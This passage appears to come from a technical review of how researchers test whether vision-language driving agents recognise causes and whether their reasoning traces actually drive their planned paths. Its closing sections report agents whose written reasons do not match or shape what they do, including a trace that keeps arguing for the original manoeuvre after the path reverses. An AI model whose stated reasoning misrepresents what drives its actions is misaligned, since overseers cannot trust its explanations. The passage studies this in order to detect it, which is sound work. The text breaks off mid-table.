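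Removal is exact if the planner receives a list of objects instead of images. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested such a planner, PlanT 2.0, which has no language model, in the CARLA simulator. They deleted one object at a time and measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and in the path (ADE). PlanT's plans also vary when the same objects arrive in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this noise and set thresholds that 99% of it stays below: 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path. An object is relevant if

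R = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

is greater than 1. If removing a car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m, then R = max(1.5, 0.2) = 1.5, and the car is relevant. The thresholds prevent false alarms, but they would miss a pedestrian who makes the car slow down by only 1 m/s.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the removals to test the popular shortcut of judging an object's importance by the network's attention weights. These weights determine how strongly information from each object flows into the plan. At the most sensitive setting, they identified 98% of relevant objects on straight single-lane roads but only about half when a scene contained two relevant objects, so checking attention weights can't replace removing objects.

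Removing an object is harder with camera images. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, use an image generator to replace each object with plausible background. Covering the object with a black rectangle would be simpler, but the agent has never seen one on a road and might respond to the rectangle itself. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal methods. The highest-rated method, which averaged 4.61 out of 5, also removes shadows and reflections. They discard a scene if, for instance, the red glow of a car's tail lights remains after the car is removed. But an image that looks natural to people may still contain traces that a network detects.

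The irrelevant object should also be about as large as the cause. Panda and colleagues found that removing larger objects tended to move the path more. Large objects are often close and therefore important, but removing them also changes more of the image. If the tester removes a lorry and then a distant litter bin, the effects may differ because the lorry is more important or because its removal changes more of the image.

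Finally, many agents use random numbers to generate a path. Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by their influence on Alpamayo 1 and repeated the test with three sets of random numbers. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, so a ranking from a single run is unreliable. The test may have caused some of this instability, because it gave the agent one still image from the front camera and blanked the other images.

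If the agent no longer brakes when the pedestrian is removed from the scene, it was responding to her. This does not show that its reasoning trace affected the braking, because removing her changes the images, the trace and the planned path together.

### Changing the reasoning trace

Testers isolate the effect of the text by keeping the images fixed and replacing the reasoning trace before the agent plans its path. In Pearl's notation, they measure P(path | do(trace = t), images). Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness to mean that the images may influence the path only through the text. This is too strict for a car, since a sentence cannot contain the exact position of every kerb. A more reasonable requirement is that changing the stated reason changes the path to fit the new reason.

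A network may react to new text for reasons that have nothing to do with its meaning, so testers need several replacements. For the trace "I slow because the pedestrian is crossing", they could use these:

| Replacement | Example | What a changed path would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own text | "I slow because the pedestrian is crossing" | The replacement procedure itself disturbs the agent |
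| Paraphrase | "I reduce speed, as someone is walking across" | The path depends on the wording |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length | The path depends on having normal text there |
| Shuffled words | "crossing the slow because is I pedestrian" | The path depends on word order |
| Reversed reason | "I keep my speed because the road is clear" | The path depends on the meaning, if the change is larger than for the paraphrase |

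In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) re-inserted each agent's own text and got the same trajectories, apart from tiny rounding differences in ORION. Any larger effect in their tests must therefore come from changing the text. They also shuffled the words of a trace that made the agent brake. If the shuffled text has the same effect as the original, the agent is not reading it as a sentence. It could still be responding to individual words such as "slow", so they also replaced the whole trace with one repeated word.

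Reversing a stated reason usually changes both the decision and its cause. In the table, "slow" becomes "keep my speed", and the crossing pedestrian becomes a clear road. If the path then changes, the agent may be following the stated decision and ignoring the stated cause. The edits by Manalu and colleagues mainly change the decision, but often change the cause too. A tester could separate the two by also trying "I keep my speed because the pedestrian is crossing" and "I slow because the road is clear". Only a response to the cause would support the claim that the agent acts for the reason it gives.

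The images can hide the influence of the text. If a stationary lorry fills the lane, a sensible agent should brake even when the trace describes a clear road. If changing the trace has little effect, the agent may be ignoring its traces, or it may be comparing them with the images and rejecting a false one. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem by testing first on empty roads, where no obstacle contradicts the text, and then adding real obstacles. Another option is a scene with two equally good paths, such as a wide road with a car parked in the middle that the agent can pass on either side. The trace could then determine which side the agent chooses without contradicting the images.

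### How large is the effect?

Manalu and colleagues measure how far each edit to a trace moves the path, subtract the movement after a paraphrase of the same trace, and compare the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. For example, if reversing a reason moves the path by 0.9 m on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the change of meaning accounts for 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 m. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3.3 m, the effect of the change of meaning is 0.6 / 3.3, or 18%, as large.

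The yardstick makes agents easier to compare, because some shift their paths more than others in response to any change in input. But the 18% figure doesn't mean that the text accounts for 18% of the decision. Blank images are unlike anything on the road and may cause an extreme reaction, which would make the text's effect look small by comparison.

The subtraction is also only approximate, because distances in different directions do not add directly. If rewording moves the path 0.3 m forwards and the new meaning moves it 0.85 m sideways, the total shift is √(0.3² + 0.85²) ≈ 0.9 m. Subtracting 0.3 m from this gives 0.6 m for the effect of the meaning, but the actual effect is 0.85 m, or 26% of the yardstick.

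An average can also hide a dangerous pattern. An average shift of 0.6 m could mean that the text moved every path by 0.6 m, or that it moved a tenth of the paths by 6 m and the rest not at all. ADE also ignores direction, so an agent that speeds up when its trace calls for a stop may get the same score as one that stops. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this second problem by measuring the signed change in how far the car plans to travel.

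### How many scenes does a test need?

Suppose an agent changes its decision in 45% of scenes when testers hide the cause and in 40% when they hide an irrelevant object. With few scenes, such a difference could easily be chance. If each condition uses its own independent scenes, the number needed per condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60] / (0.45 − 0.40)² ≈ 1,530.

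The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A test with 200 scenes per condition would usually miss such a difference, so a nonsignificant result would not show that the agent ignores causes.

Testers need fewer scenes if they make both edits to each one. In some scenes the decision is so close that any disturbance changes it, and in others it is so clear that nothing does. Both edits give the same result in these scenes, which therefore don't help measure the difference between the edits. Suppose both edits change the decision in 35% of scenes, only hiding the cause does so in 10%, and only hiding the irrelevant object in 5%. The rates are still 45% and 40%, but about 470 scenes are now enough. If the two results were unrelated within each scene, pairing would save almost nothing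 beyond what testers save by using each scene twice.

Successive images from one drive are not independent, so a hundred frames of the same car waiting at the same light are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### Supplying a different premise

Testers can also describe a change in words and ask the agent for a new path. For example, they might show it images of a green light and ask how the car would move if the light were red. This tests whether the agent can use causal knowledge to plan the car's motion.

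Chembu and colleagues created 1,000 reference trajectories for such questions. Language models worked out how the scene would change and proposed positions for the car. Programs checked that the trajectory was physically possible, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The score is the distance between the agent's trajectory and the reference.

An agent's score under a single premise can be misleading. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a green light 15 m ahead. Under the counterfactual premise that the light is red, the reference path stops at the light. With positions at one-second intervals, an agent that ignores this premise and holds its speed has an error of 7.8 m. An agent that always plans to stop within 12 m, regardless of the premise, has an error of only 1.7 m, but its error is 9.5 m under the original premise of a green light. Testers therefore need to compare the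 agent's paths under both premises.

The format of the question also matters. In 209 of the cases, the agent plans the next three seconds, which is close to its normal task. In the other 791, it must give the path the car would have taken over the last two seconds if something had been different. Driving agents do not normally do this, so a poor result on these retrospective counterfactuals may reflect the unfamiliar task as much as poor causal reasoning.

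A deeper problem is that the right answer is unknown, because no recording shows what the driver would have done at a red light. A reference path is only one reasonable possibility, so an agent that brakes earlier loses points for a choice that may be just as safe. To avoid relying on a single correct path, Foutter and colleagues paint hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes and ask a judge model whether the agent's trace and path are appropriate responses, which makes the result depend on the judge model.

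This problem applies much more to the human driver and other road users than to the agent. A tester can restore the agent's exact inputs and random numbers, change one thing and see what it would have decided. People cannot rerun their own decisions, so in this respect an agent's reasons are easier to test than a human driver's.

### When a decision has several causes

Suppose a car brakes at a red light while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The car would still brake if only the pedestrian were removed or only the light were changed, so a tester who makes one change at a time would conclude that neither matters. The definition of an active cause that Chembu and colleagues use has this weakness because it is based on removing only one thing at a time.

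Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe two slow vehicles blocking both lanes of a road. Removing either vehicle opens a lane, so a test that removes one vehicle at a time correctly identifies both as relevant.

Testers have to remove objects together to find causes that can replace each other. Trying every combination is impractical because a scene with ten objects has 1,023 combinations, including 45 pairs. A tester can start with the objects that the trace mentions and others that would justify the same action. The tester can also place each cause on an otherwise empty road. If the agent brakes for the pedestrian alone and for the red light alone, either is enough to make it brake, even though neither was necessary in the original scene.

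### A combined test in closed-loop driving

Each kind of test leaves a gap that another can fill, and a simulator allows testers to apply all four to the same decision. Most existing tests examine a single planned path, and Foutter and colleagues name closed-loop testing as an important next step for their own work. Nguyen and colleagues already replace traces during simulated drives. Once two drives diverge, however, the agent sees different images, and the tester can no longer tell the direct effect of the text from its later consequences. A combined test should therefore restart every version from the same moment:

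1. Let the agent drive until it brakes for a pedestrian. Save the state of the simulator and the agent, including the random numbers. Repeat the unchanged scene with other random numbers to measure how much the path varies by itself.
2. Ask what caused the braking and what would happen if the car kept its speed. The simulator can settle the second question.
3. Remove the pedestrian, then an irrelevant object of similar size, then any other likely cause, and finally the pedestrian and the other cause together.
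4. Restore the scene and replace the trace with the agent's own text, a paraphrase, filler and shuffled words. Change the stated decision and the stated cause separately. Blank the cameras for comparison.
5. Tell the agent to suppose that the pedestrian stays on the pavement, and record its path. Then make her stay there in the simulator. The two paths should be similar.
6. Let the drives continue for ten seconds among road users who react to the car. Record collisions, near misses and unnecessary stops, and compare them with those of an agent that had the same training without reasoning traces.

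The simulator removes objects exactly, so the tester doesn't need to edit photographs. The combination of results then narrows down what the agent is doing:

| Names the pedestrian as the cause | Brakes after her removal | Path follows a changed reason | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | It responds to her, and its trace helps to guide the car |
| Yes | No | No | It responds to her through the images, and the trace has little influence |
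| Yes | Yes | No | It brakes for something else, or a second cause is enough |
| No | No | No | It responds to her but cannot say so |

With about 15 versions of each scene, 500 scenes and three sets of random numbers, the test takes 22,500 runs, or about 62 hours of simulated driving. That much computing is manageable, but making the simulated images and people realistic enough for the results to apply to real roads is harder. Testers could check whether the results apply by repeating some of the removals and trace changes on recorded drives, where the images are real but the agent can only plan, not control the car.

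## Do current models identify what causes what on the road?

Two studies from 2026 address this question directly. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about the causes in real driving scenes. Oh and Lee trained models to reason about what would have prevented an accident, and compared their decisions with those of models without this training. The best models answer questions about causes fairly well, but there is much less evidence that this ability affects their driving decisions.

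### Sorting causes from distractors

CausalDriveBench, the benchmark by Chembu and colleagues, labels each thing the cameras can see as active if it influences the car now, dormant if it could soon do so, and a distractor otherwise. When a car goes through a junction, for example, the green light is active, a pedestrian beside the crossing is dormant and a parked car is a distractor.

An active cause may no longer be affecting the car. For example, a car that has just passed a green light would not be in the junction if the light had been red two seconds earlier. A question about that light has to refer to the past, while a question about a slow vehicle ahead can refer to the present.

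Removing one object at a time misses causes that can replace each other. Under the labelling rules, a red light and a crossing pedestrian therefore both count as active if either alone would hold the car back.

Dormant objects are the hardest to define. Chembu and colleagues count a road user as dormant only if it could affect the car through its own action within half a second and shows some sign of doing so. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb qualifies, but one who stands near the crossing and faces away does not. A parked car whose door might open doesn't qualify either, although a careful driver would watch for that. Two people labelled 50 samples independently and agreed least about dormant objects. Their agreement was 0.63 for dormant objects, 0.87 for active ones and 0.91 for distractors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

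### From recorded drives to questions

The scenes come from 850 nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Chembu and colleagues took four moments from each recording and discarded those with no road users nearby or with driving that nothing visible could explain, which left 3,189 samples. Claude Opus 4.6, a general model by Anthropic, used the images, a map and the positions of other road users to draft a diagram of the causes in each sample.

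Human reviewers corrected 46% of these diagrams. They reclassified 1,739 causes as distractors and only 314 distractors as causes, so the model tended to find too many causes. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions given to the model may be part of the reason.

A program then selected 815 varied samples, favouring those with unusual combinations of causes. Of the 7,285 questions about them, 33% concern active causes, 20% dormant objects and 47% distractors. One multiple-choice question asks what mainly allows the car to turn left: the green light, a gap in front of an oncoming tanker, a blue car behind, or the empty crossing. Other questions ask whether removing a distractor would change the car's behaviour, or whether the car could have kept going without steering if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards it.

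A question counts as counterfactual in this benchmark only if it depends on both the details of the scene and what the car did. Chembu and colleagues would class a question about what a car should do at a red light as interventional, even if it referred to the past, because anyone who knows the traffic rules can answer it.

### How well the models answered

Ten of the 13 models are driving agents and three are general vision-language models. Random guessing would get 45.8% of the answers right. The last column gives the average displacement error (ADE) of the path that each model planned for the next three seconds, compared with the recorded path:

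| Model | All questions | Active causes | Distractors | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 (general) | 70.6% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 1.27 m |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (general) | 66.0% | 56.7% | 73.5% | 3.68 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.8% | 3.97 m |
| InternVL-3.5 8B (general) | 62.9% | 64.7% | 64.3% | 7.71 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 30.3% | 78.1% | 8.10 m |
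| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 65.9% | 47.5% | 0.68 m |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 69.9% | 45.9% | 1.19 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 5.43 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 50.6% | 34.5% | 2.91 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 32.7% | 1.31 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 44.7% | 26.2% | 4.65 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 30.9% | 20.9% | 5.39 m |

The best score, 70.6%, is well above chance but still reflects many errors on questions that people answered reliably. The models have roughly 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. They are more relevant to cars, which can run only small models onboard.

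Four driving agents scored below chance, perhaps partly because unreadable answers count as wrong. An agent that guessed at random and gave readable answers only half the time would score 23%, about the same as OmniDrive. ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions and 68.7% on the yes-or-no questions, and Chembu and colleagues blame its output format for the zero.

A model's tendency to favour one answer also affects its score. Eight of the ten driving agents scored 9 to 24 percentage points higher on active causes than on distractors, while the general models scored 6.5 points lower on active causes on average. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving training teaches agents to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. A tendency to answer "yes" could produce the same pattern, because the right answer is always "no" when the question is whether removing a distractor would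 change the car's behaviour. SimLingo answered 24% of these questions correctly and OmniDrive 9%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the benchmark, some questions about removing a distractor have a counterpart, worded the same way, about removing an active cause. The right answer to the counterpart is "yes". Giving credit only when an agent answers both correctly would prevent it from benefiting on these pairs by always giving the same answer.

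Two language models also graded the reasons the models gave for their answers, scoring several qualities from 0 to 2. All 13 models were weakest at recognising that an influence depends on circumstances, with an average of 0.54. For example, a crossing vehicle may be irrelevant only while our own light is red. ORION answered more than half of the questions correctly, but its reasons averaged only 0.19, so its correct answers often lacked good reasons.

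On average, the models answered 44% of the associational questions correctly, 60% of the interventional ones and 55% of the counterfactual ones, so accuracy did not fall steadily from the lower to the higher levels of Pearl's hierarchy. The hierarchy describes what information an answer requires, and a yes-or-no question at a high level can still be easy to guess.

### What driving training does to causal knowledge

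For four of the driving agents, Chembu and colleagues also tested a general model with the same or a similar language model inside. This allows a rough estimate of what the driving training cost:

| Driving agent | General model | Change in accuracy | Reward during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL 8B | −2.3 points | Correct answers to driving questions, and a good path |
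| RecogDrive | InternVL-3.5 8B | −8.7 points | A good path only, with the language model unchanged |
| UniDrive-VLA | Qwen3-VL 8B | −11.2 points | None listed |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Cosmos-Reason2 | −33.7 points | A good trace, agreement between trace and path, and a good path |

Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement between reasoning trace and path caused the loss. To earn it, an agent has to give reasons that fit the paths it usually drives, so it might lose the ability to reason about situations that call for an unusual path. OpenREAD's reward for correct answers did not depend on the path, which could explain why it lost so little.

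The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three agents that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained one of them with a different reward. OpenREAD was trained to answer driving questions, with a language model grading its answers, which is close to the benchmark's own task. The paper's main text attributes UniDrive-VLA's 11-point loss to reward design, but the appendix does not list UniDrive-VLA among the agents trained with reinforcement learning. RecogDrive's comparison is also inexact because its language model is an older version of InternVL.

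Asking the public version of Alpamayo-R1 the same questions would be an easier test than retraining. Manalu and colleagues describe it as having the same architecture as Alpamayo 1.5 but only imitation training. If it also scored about 37%, the reward could hardly be the main cause of the loss. A much higher score would support the reward explanation but not prove it, because Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer language model.

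Chembu and colleagues looked for signs of the loss of accuracy inside the network by measuring how many independent directions of variation each layer uses to represent different questions. For all but the counterfactual questions, this number was between 43 and 58 in the last ten layers of Cosmos-Reason2 but between 1.4 and 3.7 in those of Alpamayo 1.5, so Alpamayo 1.5's last layers barely distinguish one question from another. They distinguish counterfactual questions better, and accuracy also fell less on those (18 points, compared with 35 to 47 on the others). OpenREAD showed no such collapse. This is good evidence that training changed how Alpamayo 1.5 processes questions, but either losing causal knowledge or learning to give much the same answer every time could produce these measurements.

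### Answers and planned paths

Models with better answers had only a weak tendency towards smaller path errors (a correlation of −0.1). The tendency should be stronger if knowing the causes in a scene helped a model to plan. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions, while InternVL-3.5 came fifth on the questions but twelfth on the paths. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are statistically decoupled in these models.

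With 13 models, that conclusion is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The path errors also reflect other differences. Agents with a dedicated path-planning component generally did better than models that wrote coordinates as text, and SimLingo was trained in a simulator but tested here on real streets. A network can also match a recorded path closely without any view of the road, as Ego-MLP did.

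The 1,000 alternative trajectories allow a better comparison, because they show how each model's own path changes under a new premise. They are what remained of 1,177 candidates after a final check for collisions and for leaving the permitted lanes. The results vary widely:

- ORION planned nearly the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and SimLingo in 80.4%.
- WiseAD changed its path clearly and in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, although it had answered only 39.4% of the questions correctly.
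- ImpromptuVLA had answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, but it changed its path appropriately in only 15.0% of cases.

An agent can therefore answer well without being able to turn the answer into a path, and the reverse also seems possible. In a small test on one scene, even replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace did not change its path. However, the agent gets the new premise only in words, and if it still sees a green light, it may sensibly trust its cameras. Such a failure shows that the agent cannot plan from a verbal premise, not how it would behave at a real red light.

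The distances between the models' paths and the synthetic ones are harder to interpret. Several models had smaller errors on retrospective questions than in the original scene. Chembu and colleagues suspect that these models fall back on short, generic paths, but the shorter time span may be enough to explain the smaller errors. If a model's speed estimate is off by 1 m/s, its average displacement error is 1.75 m over three seconds but only 1.25 m over two.

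### Training on what would have prevented an accident

Oh and Lee studied whether practice in retrospective counterfactual reasoning makes a model's decisions depend more on causes. They combined three collections of dashcam videos into 8,005 clips of accidents and normal driving. A vision-language model with 32 billion parameters labeled each clip with whether there is an accident, whether it involves the car with the camera, what happened and why. Each label then gives a what-if question and its answer, for example that there would have been no collision if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal, and ends with the right decision, which is to stop, decelerate or keep speed.

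They trained two versions of each of five models, one on the full labels and one on labels without the what-if question and answer. The table gives the share of correct decisions on 1,344 test clips, first without and then with the counterfactual training. The overall figures follow from the make-up of the test, in which stopping is right in a quarter of the clips, slowing down in another quarter and keeping speed in half:

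| Model | Should stop | Should decelerate | Should keep speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 1B | 20.4% → 26.2% | 29.2% → 24.9% | 78.0% → 67.2% | 51.4% → 46.4% |
| InternVL2 2B | 17.3% → 26.5% | 22.8% → 26.2% | 83.2% → 78.8% | 51.6% → 52.6% |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 20.1% → 27.8% | 25.4% → 27.4% | 74.3% → 73.8% | 48.5% → 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 21.7% → 45.7% | 38.2% → 36.7% | 59.3% → 45.1% | 44.6% → 43.2% |
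| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 16.9% → 30.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 69.7% → 53.8% | 45.8% → 41.9% |

All five models stopped more often when they should have, but kept their speed less often when they should have. Overall accuracy rose in two models and fell in three. With either kind of training, none of them did much better than a program that always keeps its speed, which would be right half the time.

Some of the extra stops are correct detections. Counterfactual training raised the share of accident clips that Qwen2.5-VL recognised from 60.9% to 75.6%, but lowered the share of accident-free clips that the model recognised from 49.4% to 32.6%. The average of the two rates hardly changed, from 55.2% to 54.1%, which suggests that the model became more likely to report an accident but no better at telling when there was one. The average changed by no more than about half a percentage point for three of the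 other models. Only InternVL2 2B improved noticeably, from 56.5% to 60.2%.

The counterfactual training made Qwen2.5-VL choose to slow down or stop more often, but the size of the increase depended on the clips. On a separate set of normal videos, it made that choice in 69% of cases with the training and 25% without it. The increase was smaller in the main test, where its error rate on clips that called for keeping speed rose from 41% to 55%.

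Reinforcement learning did not remove the shift, even though it rewarded correct decisions. After one form of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL braked needlessly on 67% of normal videos with the counterfactual training and 22% without it. The rewards included a bonus for stopping when necessary, which might have encouraged caution. When Oh and Lee removed this bonus, the gain in correct stops from the counterfactual training fell from 24.0 to 17.7 percentage points, so the bonus had strengthened the shift but could not have been its only source.

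### Fewer sideways movements

Oh and Lee also trained models with and without OmniDrive's what-if data and examined their planned paths in 5,119 ordinary scenes. The share of paths that moved at least 0.3 m sideways fell from 8.85% to 3.07%. In scenes where the human driver had moved at least 0.3 m to the left, the share fell from 29.5% to 11.2%.

Oh and Lee describe this as a conservative shift, but that is too favorable for scenes where the human driver turned or moved over, since going straight there may take the car out of its lane or too close to an obstacle. Even without the what-if data, the model missed most sideways movements. A model that rarely turns can still have a low average error on nuScenes, where most driving is straight. This may explain part of the improvement Wang and colleagues reported for OmniDrive.

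OmniDrive's data consist of forward what-if questions, so this experiment does not test retrospective reasoning. It does suggest that more than one kind of what-if training can change how often a model chooses each action, whether or not it learns anything about causes.

### Hiding the cause

The masking test is the most direct evidence on whether the models respond to causes. People changed their decisions much more often when Oh and Lee hid the cause of the coming accident than when they hid an irrelevant object or some background. The models mostly did not make this distinction:

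| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, without counterfactual training | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, with it | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| InternVL2 2B, without counterfactual training | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| InternVL2 2B, with it | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

InternVL2 2B changed its decision slightly more often when the cause was hidden, by 4.1 percentage points without counterfactual training and 4.7 with it. The training therefore barely increased the difference, and a difference of this size could be chance unless the test used several hundred scenes.

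Hiding only background changed about half of the decisions. Either the models are very sensitive to any change in the images, or their decisions vary from run to run anyway. Suppose a model chooses to stop with probability 0.4, to decelerate with 0.2 and to keep its speed with 0.4, whatever it sees. Two runs on the same video would give different decisions in 64% of cases (1 − 0.16 − 0.04 − 0.16). Oh and Lee compared each masked video with the original, but they did not repeat the original to measure how much of the change was random. Without that comparison, the test is strong evidence that the decisions do not depend reliably on the cause, but weaker evidence that the cause has no effect at all.

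A second measurement supports the same conclusion. Oh and Lee mapped which parts of the image influenced the models' answers and compared them with the object that caused the accident. For Qwen2.5-VL's answers about what to do, the overlap was 19.8% without counterfactual training and 19.9% with it.

Manalu and colleagues apply the removal test to three specialised driving agents, Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA. They remove the object that an agent names in its reasoning and let the agent reason and plan again, testing between 104 and 164 objects per agent. Without also removing irrelevant objects for comparison, they cannot show whether the agent responds to causes in particular.

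### Is it a linguistic shortcut?

Oh and Lee conclude that counterfactual reasoning works as a linguistic shortcut, in which the models learn what to say and become more cautious but don't learn to find causes in the images. The masking results support the finding about images, but it is less certain whether the caution comes from language.

The counterfactual text seems to influence the decision, which is one argument for a linguistic origin. Oh and Lee deleted the what-if question and answer from the correct labels and measured the probability each model assigned to the rest. The models with counterfactual training assigned it a lower probability than the others did. But their training had always included a what-if question at that point, so deleting it would lower the probability of the remaining text even if the question had no effect on the decision.

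In another test, Oh and Lee added text to normal videos. If words such as "danger" triggered the braking, text about hazards should cause more braking than harmless text. Without counterfactual training, Qwen2.5-VL braked in 33% of cases with hazard text and 28% with harmless text. With the training, it braked less often with hazard text (72%) than with harmless text (79%). Oh and Lee accept that associations with hazard words cannot explain the shift by themselves.

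The format of the labels may explain the odd result. For an accident clip, the label describes how the collision would have been avoided if its cause had been absent, and the right decision is usually to slow down or stop. For a normal clip, the label describes how a collision would have happened if something had gone wrong, and the right decision is to keep speed. A model trained on these labels could learn to brake after reassuring text and keep going after alarming text. That would be a linguistic shortcut, but it would result from how these labels are written and might not arise with a different format.

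People who checked the labels for 100 clips also found serious errors or invented objects in 14 of them. Oh and Lee repeated the main test on the other 86 and reported the same trends, but only nine of those clips called for stopping, so a single clip could change a result for stopping by 11 percentage points.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the best driving agents. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters and learned from 6,661 clips, while NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 3.7 million reasoning traces. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA designed to run in a car, has only 2 billion parameters, so the models' size is a weaker reason for doubt than their method. Oh and Lee did not test CF-VLA, which learns to correct its own plan towards what a human driver did. Those corrections can tell the car to accelerate as well as to brake.

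### When caution helps and when it creates hazards

General caution and causal understanding can lead to the same decision in a dangerous scene. In the earlier example of a ball rolling into the road, the car should brake if the probability of a child running out is above 0.1. An agent that understands the scene raises its estimate when it sees the ball. A merely cautious agent might brake whenever the probability is above 0.01. Both brake for the ball, but only the cautious agent brakes on an empty street where the probability is 0.02. Both would therefore score well on a test made up mainly of accidents.

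Normal scenes are far more common on the road than in such a test. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerous and Qwen2.5-VL brakes whenever it reports an accident. The counterfactual training raised its detection rate by 14.7 percentage points and its false alarm rate by 16.8 points. In 100,000 scenes, the trained model would detect about 15 more dangerous scenes and brake needlessly about 16,800 more times, which is more than 1,100 needless brakings for each additional dangerous scene detected.

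This could still be worthwhile if each needless braking delayed the car by only a second or two. Slowing down gently does little harm when the view is poor and nobody is close behind, and it gives the agent more time to see what is there. But if even one in 1,100 needless brakings led to an equally serious crash, the benefit would be gone.

How hard the car brakes can determine whether it is hit from behind. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and another car is following 20 m behind at the same speed, with a driver who takes one second to react. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39 m, which leaves the rear car 59 m to stop. The rear car covers 25 m before its driver brakes and needs another 39 m at the same braking rate, or 64 m in total, so the cars collide. If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the rear driver can avoid a collision by braking at about 2.1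 m/s².

To brake safely, an agent has to consider how its braking will affect the traffic behind it. CausalDriveBench does not encourage this, because Chembu and colleagues cleaned up its diagrams with a rule that classes every road user behind the car as a distractor, on the grounds that they rarely influence how the car drives. If an agent braked gently because a lorry was close behind, it would be right about the cause, but the benchmark would class the lorry as irrelevant.

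## Does the stated reason determine what the car does?

An agent can state the right cause and still plan its path from something else. Researchers test this by replacing the reasoning trace, and the results vary by agent. One agent planned almost as well when its trace contained a contradictory decision. ORION responds to changes in its text, but not to what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning, although researchers disagree about how strongly.

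### Planning from the car's own motion

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) examined which inputs a plan depends on. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives with detailed annotations. For each sample, they gave GPT-4.1 the annotations and the human driver's future path, and it wrote an explanation ending in a decision. The agents also received the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal as text.

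Song and colleagues then trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 7 billion parameters, leaving out different parts of the data. The table shows nuPlan's planning scores (higher is better) and the path error over three seconds:

| What the agent had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route text | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.33 m |
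| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.33 m |
| Motion and route text only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.32 m |
| Images, reasoning and text without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 0.78 m |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 | 2.26 m |

An agent with neither images nor reasoning did as well as one with both, much as Ego-MLP did on nuScenes. OmniDrive depended on the motion and route text in the same way, even though it was trained on what-if questions.

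These scores show that the agents did not need reasoning to do well on this test, but they don't show that an agent with a reasoning trace ignores it. Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for not changing a trained agent's reasoning, although Song and colleagues did run one such test. When they replaced the decision in the agent's trace with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. If the agent had followed the wrong decisions, the score should have fallen much further.

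The rest of the trace stayed in place, so the agent could still have inferred the right action from its description of the scene. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because replacing the images with contradictory ones also had almost no effect.

Changing the motion text had a large effect. Song and colleagues added a false sideways velocity, equal to a tenth of the car's speed, to the motion text given to an agent that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The end of its planned path moved by 5.9 m on average, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre then changed direction, but the trace still contained an argument for the original manoeuvre in every sample they inspected.

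A driver can reasonably rely on the speedometer, so sensitivity to the car's speed is not a fault in itself. The mirrored positions are stronger evidence of a fault, because the images and the agent's reasoning both supported the other direction.

### Agreement without influence

ORION shows that agreement between stated intention and action can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues drove it through simulated scenes that each had one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, and used three language models to label the car's intended action in each trace. ORION's action was compatible with its stated intention along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scene and the distance to the feature. Compatibility fell to 40% for Alpamayo-R1 close to a crossing pedestrian, and to 13% for Alpamayo 1.5 on the approach to a stopped car.

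Then they replaced ORION's text on an empty road with a green light. The table shows how this changed the distance that the car planned to cover in the next three seconds:

| Replacement text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
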